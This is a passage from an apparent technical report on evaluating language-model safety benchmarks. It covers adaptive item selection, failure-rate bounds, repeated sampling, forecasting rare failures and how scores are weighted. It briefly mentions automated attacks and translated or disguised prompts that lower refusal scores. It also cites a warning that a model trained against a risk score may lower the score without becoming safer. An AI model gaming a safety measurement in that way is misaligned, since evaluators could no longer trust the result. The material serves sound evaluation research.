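Random choice does slightly better than adaptive testing on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. Random items scored with IRT also reach 0.97 on SafetyBench, so the problem there must be the choice of items rather than the scoring. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten of their 29 models and estimated the discrimination of 11,435 items from the other 19, so many of the highest estimates probably reflect chance. Adaptive testing did better at first on SafetyBench, with an agreement of about 0.71 after 19 items, compared with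 0.46 for random choice. But random choice reached 0.90 sooner than any other method, at about 556 items.

### Predicting when selection will help

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest calculating the coefficient of variation of the fitted discriminations as a quick check before building an adaptive test. A high value should mean that a few items provide most of the information, so choosing those items should work better than choosing at random. The advantage is smaller if all the items discriminate about equally.

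| Benchmark | Variation in discrimination | Adaptive agreement minus the better random result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 0.97 | +0.04 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | −0.15 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | +0.16 |

These gains are for the subset sizes in the previous table, and the better random result is the higher of the results from raw and IRT scoring. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.31, whereas the check predicts a positive correlation. Using the 19-item result for SafetyBench changes it to 0.20. Both figures are weak evidence because there are only six benchmarks and the subset sizes differ, but the check clearly isn't reliable.

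Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench don't fit the check, which they call a rule of thumb. The check may fail partly because it ignores difficulty. The items in SimpleSafetyTests have fairly similar discrimination, but a random 20 will include many that nearly every model passes. Counting the items that at least a few models fail might predict the gain better. The check also treats errors in the discrimination estimates as real variation, which could explain why it is so misleading for SafetyBench.

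*How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a student project at Stanford by Katupputhur Ramprasath, reports a much stronger pattern, with a correlation of −0.94 across six benchmarks between how concentrated the discriminations were and the share of items needed to recover the ranking. This is weak support because the protocol doesn't hold any models out, and some fitted discriminations exceeded 100, a sign of items that happen to split the cohort perfectly. On BBQ, the social bias test, no method exceeded a rank correlation of 0.65 even with 20% of the items, perhaps because BBQ covers several kinds of bias that one ability can't summarise.

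### Short tests for several benchmarks at once

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors in its eight benchmarks and built a fixed 25-item test for each factor. It compared each test with random sets of items on held-out models. Each random set had as many items from each benchmark as the test did and used the same method to predict full scores, so any difference comes from the choice of items.

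| Factor | Error with chosen items | Error with random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items lowers the error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm. If these errors use the usual 0-to-1 scale, even the best test is typically wrong by about four percentage points. That is accurate enough to spot a model that often complies with harmful requests, but not to compare models that score 98% and 99%. The errors may be smaller for models that pass nearly every item, but the study doesn't report those separately.

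For single benchmarks, the researchers used adaptive testing. With about ten items, this estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items did, and ranked the models with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the advantage narrowed to 4–21%. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

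Adaptive testing kept its advantage for longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. At 25 items, its error was 22% lower than with random choice, which needed about 55 items to match it. Beyond 100 items, the difference was within the error bars. A fixed test with items chosen by information did better than random choice between 10 and 50 items and worse after that.

The quantity a short test estimates can matter more than how its items are chosen. OR-Bench-Hard scores run opposite to the refusal scores. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the rank correlation obtained with 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82. The researchers report that this gain was larger than the gain from replacing random choice with any selection method they tested.

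### Why high rank agreement can mislead

A short test can reproduce most of a ranking while putting the safest models in the wrong order. Suppose it ranks 77 models correctly except for the safest 19, which it puts in random order. The rank correlation with the true order is still 0.985 on average, because those 19 models can only move within the top 19 places. If the safest 35 are in random order, the average correlation is about 0.91, still above the 0.90 that Spagliardi and colleagues use as their target.

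Rank correlation is also a lenient measure for their groups of ten held-out models. Swapping every neighbouring pair in the ranking (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) still gives a correlation of 0.94.

Anthropic Red Team is a harder case than these examples suggest. Of its 77 models, 67 score above 0.95, so a typical group of ten includes about nine of them. The agreement was 0.91, but it would have been around 0.34 if the short test had put those 67 in random order, so the short test can separate some of them. However, the 67 range from models with dozens of failures to models with one, and the agreement doesn't show whether the short test can order the safest 20 or 30.

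Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, propose a more revealing measure. It is the smallest gap between two models' full scores at which a short test ranks the better model higher at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51% of the pairs among 32 models of similar size were too close to order reliably. Comparing similar models reliably often took about 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random was competitive with the other methods.

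Their measure also showed differences between selection methods that rank correlation did not. With ten MMLU-Pro questions, an IRT-based method and random selection had the same rank correlation, but the IRT-based method could detect smaller gaps.

Yauney and colleagues studied only capability benchmarks, where the best models usually scored well above the others and mid-ranked models were harder to order. On a saturated safety benchmark, scores cluster at the top, so the models that people most want to compare are likely to be the hardest to rank.

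When two models pass nearly every item, a small random sample of items often fails to show which is safer. If their true pass rates are 99% and 97%, the safer model scores higher on a test of 25 random items 45% of the time, the two tie 44% of the time, and the less safe model scores higher 11% of the time. Harder items should separate the models better, provided that performance on them reflects the same tendency as performance on the rest.

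### Testing selection within the safest group

Neither safety study reports rank agreement between the short test and the full benchmark among its safest models. An analyst could calculate it from the existing data by taking held-out models with full scores above, say, 0.98 and comparing their order on the two. The selected items count towards both rankings, so it would be better to leave them out of the full score. The overlap hardly matters when six items are selected from 5,694, but it does when 63 are selected from 100, a subset size that Spagliardi and colleagues also report for SimpleSafetyTests.

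The result would be hard to interpret without also comparing how these models rank on random halves of the full benchmark. If the two halves rank the models differently, no short test should be expected to reproduce the full ranking. If the halves agree with each other but not with the short test, the short test has too few items or the wrong ones.

The small gaps between models suggest that ordering the whole group would take many items. Hofmann and colleagues describe a rule that ends an adaptive test once the standard error is smaller than the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Under this rule, tests of one model in training took from about 20 to over 80 items. On Anthropic Red Team, the abilities of the 67 models above 0.95 span 4.87 units, so the average gap is 0.074. A standard error that small requires about 184 units of information, or at least 735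 items with a discrimination of 1, even if they all match the model's level. The benchmark has only 1,000 items, and most are far too easy for these models. If its items have roughly that discrimination, the test would run out of useful ones long before reaching that standard error.

A short test's agreement with the benchmark its items came from also can't show that it measures safety well. Hofmann and colleagues checked whether a model's results on one capability benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Spagliardi and colleagues rejected this approach for safety because safety benchmarks cover different harms. Their objection is fair in general, but HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree closely enough that the check is worth trying on them. If items chosen from HarmBench predict held-out models' ranks on SORRY-Bench better than random HarmBench items do, the chosen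 items measure more than what is peculiar to HarmBench.

### What selection for information leaves out

IRT scoring already gives little weight to a single unusual weakness in a generally cautious model. Selecting items by information can make the problem worse by leaving out the item that would reveal the weakness.

Models with similar overall scores can behave differently on individual items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 41 pairs of models were so close in ability that a 40-item test couldn't separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in the median pair still got different results on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items. Some of those differences are noise from the models or judges, but a short test of ability doesn't show the rest.

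#### Missing categories

AIR-Bench covers 314 detailed categories of risk, and a six-item test can include at most six of them. The six items may predict the overall ranking because models that refuse one kind of request usually refuse others, but they can't show whether a particular model has a problem in an area such as child safety or election fraud. Choosing items from each difficulty quartile doesn't fix this, because it spreads them across levels of difficulty instead of kinds of harm.

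#### Rare failures

Suppose a new model fails ten of 1,000 items, and every earlier model passed those ten. A random set of 51 items has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. A set chosen by any of these methods cannot include any, because the variance filter removes items with uniform results before selection starts. The chosen set can therefore rank earlier models much better than a random set does, but be much worse at catching a new kind of failure.

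#### Future models

Item selection relies on new models resembling the training models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no training model answers certain questions correctly, a fitted IRT model gives them all the same difficulty, so they can't help distinguish stronger models that come later. Safety items that every training model passes have the opposite problem, since a later model may fail some of them for reasons that earlier data couldn't reveal. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly as new results arrive, but there will be new results for the discarded items only if someone keeps running them.

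The evidence on how quickly a selection goes out of date is mixed. Rubinstein and colleagues trained their method on older models and tested it on newer ones, and it was as accurate on MMLU as with a random split. But they cite earlier work in which predictions became much worse when the test models were stronger than the training models. They name changes in architecture, training methods and objectives as the main threat to their method, and a new approach to safety training is such a change.

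Developers can also train for a short test more easily, whether or not they mean to. An adaptive test always starts with the same item, and its most informative items will come up often. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which concerns choosing whole benchmarks instead of single items, warns that developers may overfit to a narrow selection. It suggests including some mandatory parts before choosing the rest, and running the full set periodically. On AIR-Bench, one mandatory item per category would require 314 items, more than 50 times as many as the adaptive test used.

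## What to do with items that every model passes

Items that every model passes cannot help rank the current models, so a team that only wants a ranking can drop them. Whether to keep running them depends on what else people want from the benchmark.

Suppose every model passes 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Of the other 100, model A fails 50 and model B fails 40. Their overall scores are 95% and 96%, which look similar and reassuring, but on the 100 items that at least one model fails, they score 50% and 60%. The 900 easy items also take nine-tenths of the budget. Without them, an evaluator could collect ten answers to each of the remaining 100 items on the same budget.

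High averages can create false confidence too. Li and colleagues interviewed safety benchmark developers, one of whom worried that benchmarks give model developers "a false sense" of safety. Another thought that companies often publish them for public relations, since a bad score has no clear consequences.

One reason to keep items that every model passes is that they support the benchmark's claims about coverage. If a benchmark claims to cover child safety, deleting its child safety items leaves that claim without evidence. The items can also reveal damage from retraining. If a new version of a model starts to fail 2% of requests of one kind, 50 items of that kind have a 64% chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 10% for five items.

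A failure on such an item is also very informative. Information theory measures the surprise of a result with probability P as −log₂ P bits. If an item has a 99.9% chance of passing, a pass gives 0.0014 bits and a failure gives 10. The average is only 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for an item that passes half the time. Most runs therefore add almost no information, but a failure suggests something has gone wrong with the model, the judge or the test software.

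### A monitoring set and a comparison set

A benchmark team can get most of both benefits by splitting the items in two and never averaging the results together.

| | Monitoring set | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Every current model passes them, and they span all the harms the benchmark claims to cover | Several current models fail them |
| When to run | After each retraining and before each release | When comparing models |
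| What to report | Number of failures and an upper limit on the failure rate, for each kind of harm | Scores with error bars |
| What a failure leads to | A person reads the response, and the evaluator repeats the item | A lower score |
| When to change | When new harms appear or the wording goes out of date | When every model passes an item |

An item that every model now passes would move from the comparison set to the monitoring set. It could move back if new models start to fail it.

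The monitoring set needs a rule for false alarms. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing each of 900 items, a run has a 59% chance of including at least one failure even when nothing has changed. Suppose the old version passed everything and the new version fails five items. If both versions were equally likely to fail, the chance that all five failures would come from the new version is 1 in 32. That justifies rerunning both versions many times on those five items and judging them only on the new answers.

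Parts of this arrangement appear in published work. Stanford CRFM uses SimpleSafetyTests as a minimum that any model should meet, which amounts to a monitoring set. To keep a benchmark useful for comparisons, Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic refreshes and rotating hidden subsets. They also want benchmark developers to decide at the design stage when to revise, expand or retire a test.

### What a run without failures shows

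The earlier approximation for the 95% upper limit on a failure rate after n independent passes, 3/n, is known as the rule of three. The exact limit is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 400 items and no failures, the rule of three (3/n) and the exact calculation both give a 95% upper limit of about 0.75% on the failure rate. With ten items, the rule gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded, and it becomes 4.6 for a 99% limit.

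Even a few failures raise the limit considerably:

| Failures out of 400 | Approximate 95% upper limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.75% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.6% |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 2.3% |

A benchmark can set a low upper limit on a model's overall failure rate and still give very weak evidence about each kind of harm. The 5,694-item version of AIR-Bench has about 18 items for each of its 314 categories. If a model passed them all, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.05% overall but 15% for a single category.

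Even ordinary rewording can produce a request that the limit doesn't cover. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a language model to write 25 plain paraphrases, without jailbreaks, of each of 309 harmful requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A typical paraphrase has a smaller effect than the worst of 25, but real users also phrase requests in many ways. A limit based on one wording per request is therefore weak evidence about other wordings.

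#### A Bayesian limit

The beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient starting distribution of failure rates in a Bayesian analysis. Its average is a/(a + b). After n passes and no failures, it becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the 95% limit is the rate below which 95% of this new distribution lies.

| Starting distribution | Limit before any test | Limit after 400 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), which is uniform | 95% | 0.74% |
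| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys' prior | 99.4% | 0.48% |
| Beta(1, 999), with an average of 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.21% |

The uniform distribution gives almost the same answer as the exact formula. The last distribution has as much influence as 998 additional passes, so most of the apparent evidence comes from the analyst's assumption. An even stronger assumption can reduce the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to zero. This happens if the analyst assigns a 50% probability to the model never failing and spreads the rest uniformly over the possible failure rates, because 400 passes then raise that 50% to 99.8%.

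A Bayesian limit is reasonable when independent evidence, such as results from an earlier version of the model, supports the starting distribution. The report should then show the limit before and after the test, so readers can see how much the test changed it.

#### Sample sizes for rare failures

To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 independent trials with no failures. A model whose true rate is 0.05% would pass every trial only 22% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.01% would do so 74% of the time. A test of this size will therefore often fail to confirm that a model meets the standard even when it does.

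Comparing two models takes far more responses. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

responses, where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 per model, or 59 answers to each item on a 400-item benchmark. The expected numbers of failures are 24 and 47. Telling 1% from 2% takes a tenth as many responses, because what matters is roughly the number of failures.

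#### Many answers to the same items

Repeating the same items is not a substitute for adding new ones, because repeated answers to the same item are not independent. Suppose a model passes all 400 items ten times each. The upper limit on its average failure rate is 3/4,000, or 0.075%, for those exact prompts, but it is still 0.75% for new prompts of the same kind. If a model always fails 0.7% of such prompts and never fails the rest, a set of 400 has about a 6% chance of including none of the prompts it fails, and repeating that set would not reveal them.

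A compromise is the effective sample size, used earlier for models from the same developer. If two answers to the same item correlate at r, m answers to each of n items are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent answers. In the example, that gives 2,105 if r is 0.1 and 727 if r is 0.5, with limits of 0.14% and 0.41%. But a run without failures provides no way to estimate r. The analyst has to borrow a value from other models or harder items, and near-ceiling items may behave differently.

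### Failures that appear only with repetition

Sampling repeated answers is still the best way to find which items a model sometimes fails. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful assistance. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers with normal randomness.

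| Model | Requests failed on the single answer | Requests failed at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request as failed whether one of its 10,000 answers was bad or 5,000 were, so it isn't a failure rate. Rare judge errors can also inflate it. A judge that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failed even if every answer was good. For Olmo, the false-flag rate can't be much above one in 50,000, or more requests would have been flagged. But the judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers, so a person should check a sample of the flags before anyone concludes that Llama-3.1-8B can fail three-quarters of the requests.

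*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows that collecting more answers per prompt can reveal many new failing items without changing the overall failure rate. Broadwater and Broadwater ran AIR-Bench on two small models, first with five answers per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150.

| | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
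| Failure rate with 5 answers per prompt | 0.63% | 7.50% |
| Failure rate with 150 answers per prompt | 0.63% | 7.54% |
| Prompts failed at least once in 5 answers | 84 | 771 |
| Prompts failed at least once in 150 answers | 290 | 1,554 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate how often these models fail on AIR-Bench, but not to list the prompts that need fixing. In the longer run, Gemma failed 214 prompts that it had passed five times out of five. Of the 84 prompts that Gemma failed in the short run, eight produced no failures in 150 new answers. Some of these failures may also be judge errors, because the judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 checked responses.

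#### Choosing which items to repeat

An evaluator who can't collect 150 answers to every prompt has to choose which prompts get them. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to predict failures from the text of each prompt, using only the five-answer results. They then used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five times. For Gemma, the top tenth of this ranking held 561 prompts, and 40 of them later failed, compared with about 21 expected from a random choice. For Qwen, 201 of 493 failed, compared with about 79.

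A much simpler rule did nearly as well as the classifier. It ranks each prompt by its similarity to the five closest prompts that have already failed. This found 1.7 times as many failures as random choice for Gemma and 2.4 times as many for Qwen, while the classifier found 1.9 and 2.5 times as many. A benchmark team could therefore start with the simple rule. Both methods need some known failures, so a team whose model has passed everything would have to use failures from another model, which may fail on different prompts.

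#### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe copy, sample answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it:

weight = probability under the original / probability under the copy

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in 10. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two rates. In 500 samples, the copy should give the answer about 50 times, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The original would probably not have given the answer at all in 500 tries.

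The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models. The copy must also give the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it almost never gives one kind, the estimate is likely to be too low.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may be more likely to fail one item than another even if it has always passed both, and pass/fail scores don't record this difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to predict failures among far more prompts than the evaluation contains.

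They estimate each prompt's failure probability p and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which spreads out the small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

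In this invented example, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the rest.

| Share of prompts at or above the score | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

With one answer per prompt, the evaluation would probably record no failures. The worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to make the model fail about one time in five.

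#### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all evaluation sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

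Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt's failure probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the evaluation.

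Angell and colleagues tested their own estimates with a similar forecast. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, used 30% to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and found that the forecasts agreed well with the observed results. This was an easy test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and both groups would contain paraphrases of the same requests.

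*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports much worse results on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because its error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, based on 250, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

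The likely cause is that real prompts come in many kinds, some of them rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is in a language that a model's safety training barely covered. An evaluation of 400 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no such requests, while 100,000 requests would include about 100. The fitted line then describes only the common requests, and the worst failures come from the rare ones. The prompts in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests were more uniform, because one model wrote every prompt about a given substance from similar instructions. This may explain why their method underestimated the worst case only 34% of the time.

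Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so evaluators should also check the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

A high forecast failure rate is a good reason to investigate even when every item has passed, but a low one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the evaluation may not contain the kind of request that causes the worst failures.

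### Harder replacements

When a comparison set runs out of items that models fail, the team needs harder ones. Common approaches are to place a request late in a long conversation, translate it, or disguise its purpose. Each also changes what the item measures. A model may pass because it didn't understand the translated request or lost track of the request in a long conversation. Pairing each harmful item with a harmless one of the same length and language helps detect this, because if a model can't follow the harmless request, passing the harmful item isn't good evidence that it resisted the harmful request.

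Rewording existing items produces harder ones with less effort. Angell and colleagues found that some paraphrases raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Under ordinary sampling, the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

Changing only the format or language may not keep a benchmark useful for long. Akhtar and colleagues found that free-answer tests were about as saturated as fixed-option ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. Few of the benchmarks test safety, so these comparisons are only a rough guide for safety benchmarks.

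Scores on a new set also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. If the average falls from 98% to 70% because the new items are harder, that doesn't mean the models have become less safe. Running the old and new sets on the same models at least once lets readers separate a change in the test from a change in the models.

### Items chosen because a model failed them

Choosing hard items by running a model on many candidates and keeping those it fails makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose models A and B are equally safe. Each fails 20 of 1,000 candidates half the time and always passes the rest, and the two sets of 20 don't overlap. A fails about ten items in one run, and these become the new test. On a second run, A fails about five of the ten and B fails none.

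A's failure rate on these items falls from 100% to 50% without any change in the model. This is regression to the mean, because the selection favoured items on which A was unlucky, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. A careless developer could mistake the drop for the effect of a safety fix. Fresh answers remove this error, but the gap between A and B is still misleading because the test contains only A's weak points.

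Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured such effects with 18 language models on four tests of reading and common sense. To filter the items, they trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of them and removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this with each of the 18 models.

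On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Nearly every model fell several places when it was the filter, and none rose.

The filter also disproportionately selected items on which human annotators disagreed, and stronger filters did so more. On a safety benchmark, the same tendency would raise the share of mislabelled items. If four of 1,000 items reward the wrong response, and a good model fails those four and eight others, the mislabelled items are 0.4% of the original set and a third of the items it failed.

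The bias comes from selecting items that one model got wrong, so it should also affect current models, even though the models in this study are small and old by current standards and classified text instead of refusing requests. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which would spread the disadvantage across those models but still favour disputed items.

For a safety benchmark, a sensible procedure is to find candidate items using models that won't appear in the comparison, preferably from several developers. People should then check every item's scoring and calculate the published scores only from new answers. If they used a compared model to choose items, they should note this on the leaderboard.

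### Who does the maintenance

All this takes continuing work, and benchmark developers have little reason to do it. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers between November 2025 and January 2026, and only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset, because he thinks a prompt stops being valid once anyone else has seen it. The other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of the four had meant to maintain his but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone used it. Another couldn't easily get the new data an update would need.

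Three of the five people named saturation as a common reason for abandoning a benchmark, but the field has no agreed rules for retiring one. Those who worked in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on adversarial testing by people, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. These evaluations change constantly and can stay difficult, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't use them to compare models.

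Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent the whole field. Still, if most published safety benchmarks are left unchanged, many will become monitoring sets by default. Leaderboards that still list these benchmarks could leave them out of the ranking and report each model's number of failures and an upper limit on its failure rate.

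## How to weight items and combine them into a score

A simple average of passes and failures treats every failure as equally bad, so a model loses as many points for writing an insult as for explaining how to grow a pathogen. Any other rule needs weights, and people disagree about what they should represent.

### Nominal and effective weight

An item's nominal weight is the number by which the scoring rule multiplies its result. In a simple average of 1,000 items, each item has a nominal weight of 1/1,000. Its effective weight is its share of the differences between models' total scores:

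effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the item with the total / variance of the total

If the items are uncorrelated, an item's influence on the ranking is proportional to its assigned weight times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass rate. The standard deviation is 0.10 at a pass rate of 0.99 and 0.49 at 0.60, so under equal weights the easier item has about a fifth as much influence as the harder one.

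In the earlier benchmark of 90 items with a pass rate of 0.99 and ten with a pass rate of 0.60, the easy items have 90% of the nominal weight. They would have 27% of the effective weight if all the items were uncorrelated. With the correlations assumed earlier, they have 39%, because correlated failures across so many easy items add up. Effective weight matters for comparing models. For describing one model, each failure lowers the score by the item's nominal weight, regardless of how other models perform.

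The same thing happens when a leaderboard averages whole benchmarks. HELM Safety gives each of its five benchmarks a nominal weight of 20%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists October 2025 scores for six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. The effective weights can be calculated from these scores.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest score | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
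|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 to 0.98 | 20% | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 to 1.00 | 20% | 9% |
| BBQ | 0.93 to 0.99 | 20% | 5% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 to 1.00 | 20% | 4% |
| XSTest | 0.95 to 0.99 | 20% | Under 1% |

Ranking the six models by HarmBench alone would change the order only by swapping Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, whose HarmBench scores differ by 0.01. XSTest, the only one of the five benchmarks designed to detect over-refusal, had almost no influence on the order. Six models are too few to estimate these percentages precisely, but HarmBench clearly influenced the order much more than XSTest did.

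Dividing each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation before averaging evens out the benchmarks' influence on the average. For these six models, it would make one point on XSTest count more than 17 times as much as one point on HarmBench. Much of the magnified variation in XSTest scores would be noise, because the six scores have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, and a score of 97% on 450 items has a standard error of 0.8 points.

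#### Weights that nobody chose

The number of items in a category can set its weight by accident. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A simple average therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

Averaging benchmarks instead of items gives more weight to each item in a small benchmark. On HELM Safety, one failure among the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests lowers the overall average by 0.2 percentage points, while one failure among the roughly 1,000 items of Anthropic Red Team lowers it by 0.02. When Stanford CRFM launched the leaderboard, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo each failed one SimpleSafetyTests item, a request for an email persuading strangers to send money. That failure lowered each model's average as much as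 about ten failures on Anthropic Red Team would have.

Leaving out a kind of item gives it a weight of zero. Stanford CRFM's overall average includes only the plain version of HarmBench, although CRFM also ran nine models on a version with an automated attack added to each prompt. Scores on the attacked version were 25.9% lower on average, and some models changed order. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain version (0.90 to 0.85) but lower under attack (0.60 to 0.77).

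### Two models under seven scoring rules

Suppose a benchmark has four categories of 225 items each about minor harms, and a fifth category of 100 items about severe harms. Model A fails eight items, two in each minor-harm category. Model B fails only two items, both about severe harms.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.2% | 99.8% | B |
| Number of failures | 8 | 2 | B |
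| Average of the five category scores | 99.3% | 99.6% | B |
| IRT ability, if all items discriminate equally | Lower | Higher | B |
| Average with severe items weighted 20 | 99.7% | 98.6% | A |
| Worst category | 99.1% | 98.0% | A |
| No severe failure allowed | Meets the limit | Exceeds it | A |

The simple average and the number of failures always rank models in the same order if the models answer the same items. When most items nearly always pass, the number of failures is easier to understand, especially when split by severity. For example, "eight failures, none severe" is more informative than a score of 99.2%.

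Scoring each category separately and then averaging those scores keeps large categories from dominating the result. With 100 severe items and 225 minor ones, a severe item counts 2.25 times as much as a minor one, but only because its category is smaller. If the team wrote 125 more severe items, the two kinds of item would count equally.

The 2PL model gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, and failing an item lowers the score by that item's discrimination. Model A would therefore rank higher only if the average discrimination of the severe items were more than four times that of the minor ones. The harm a failure would do does not affect the result.

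Ranking models by their worst category score encourages developers to fix their model's weakest area, which an average may hide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives AIR-Bench scores in four broad categories. Qwen3 235B has a higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.79 against 0.74) but a lower worst score (0.61 against 0.64), because it does badly on system and operational risks.

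The worst category's score also depends partly on luck. Suppose a model truly fails 1% of items in each of ten categories, with 100 items per category. There is a 56% chance that at least one category will show three or more failures. The more categories a benchmark has, the worse its models look under this rule, so a worst-category score needs an error bar that accounts for the number of categories.

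The strictness of a limit of zero severe failures depends on the number of severe items. With 100 severe items, a model with a true failure rate of 1% on such items has a 37% chance of meeting the limit, while with 1,000 it would need a rate of 0.1% to have the same chance. A developer or benchmark team could make the limit easier to meet by deleting severe items, so anyone who uses such a limit should state the number of severe items next to the result.

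#### The cost of unequal weights

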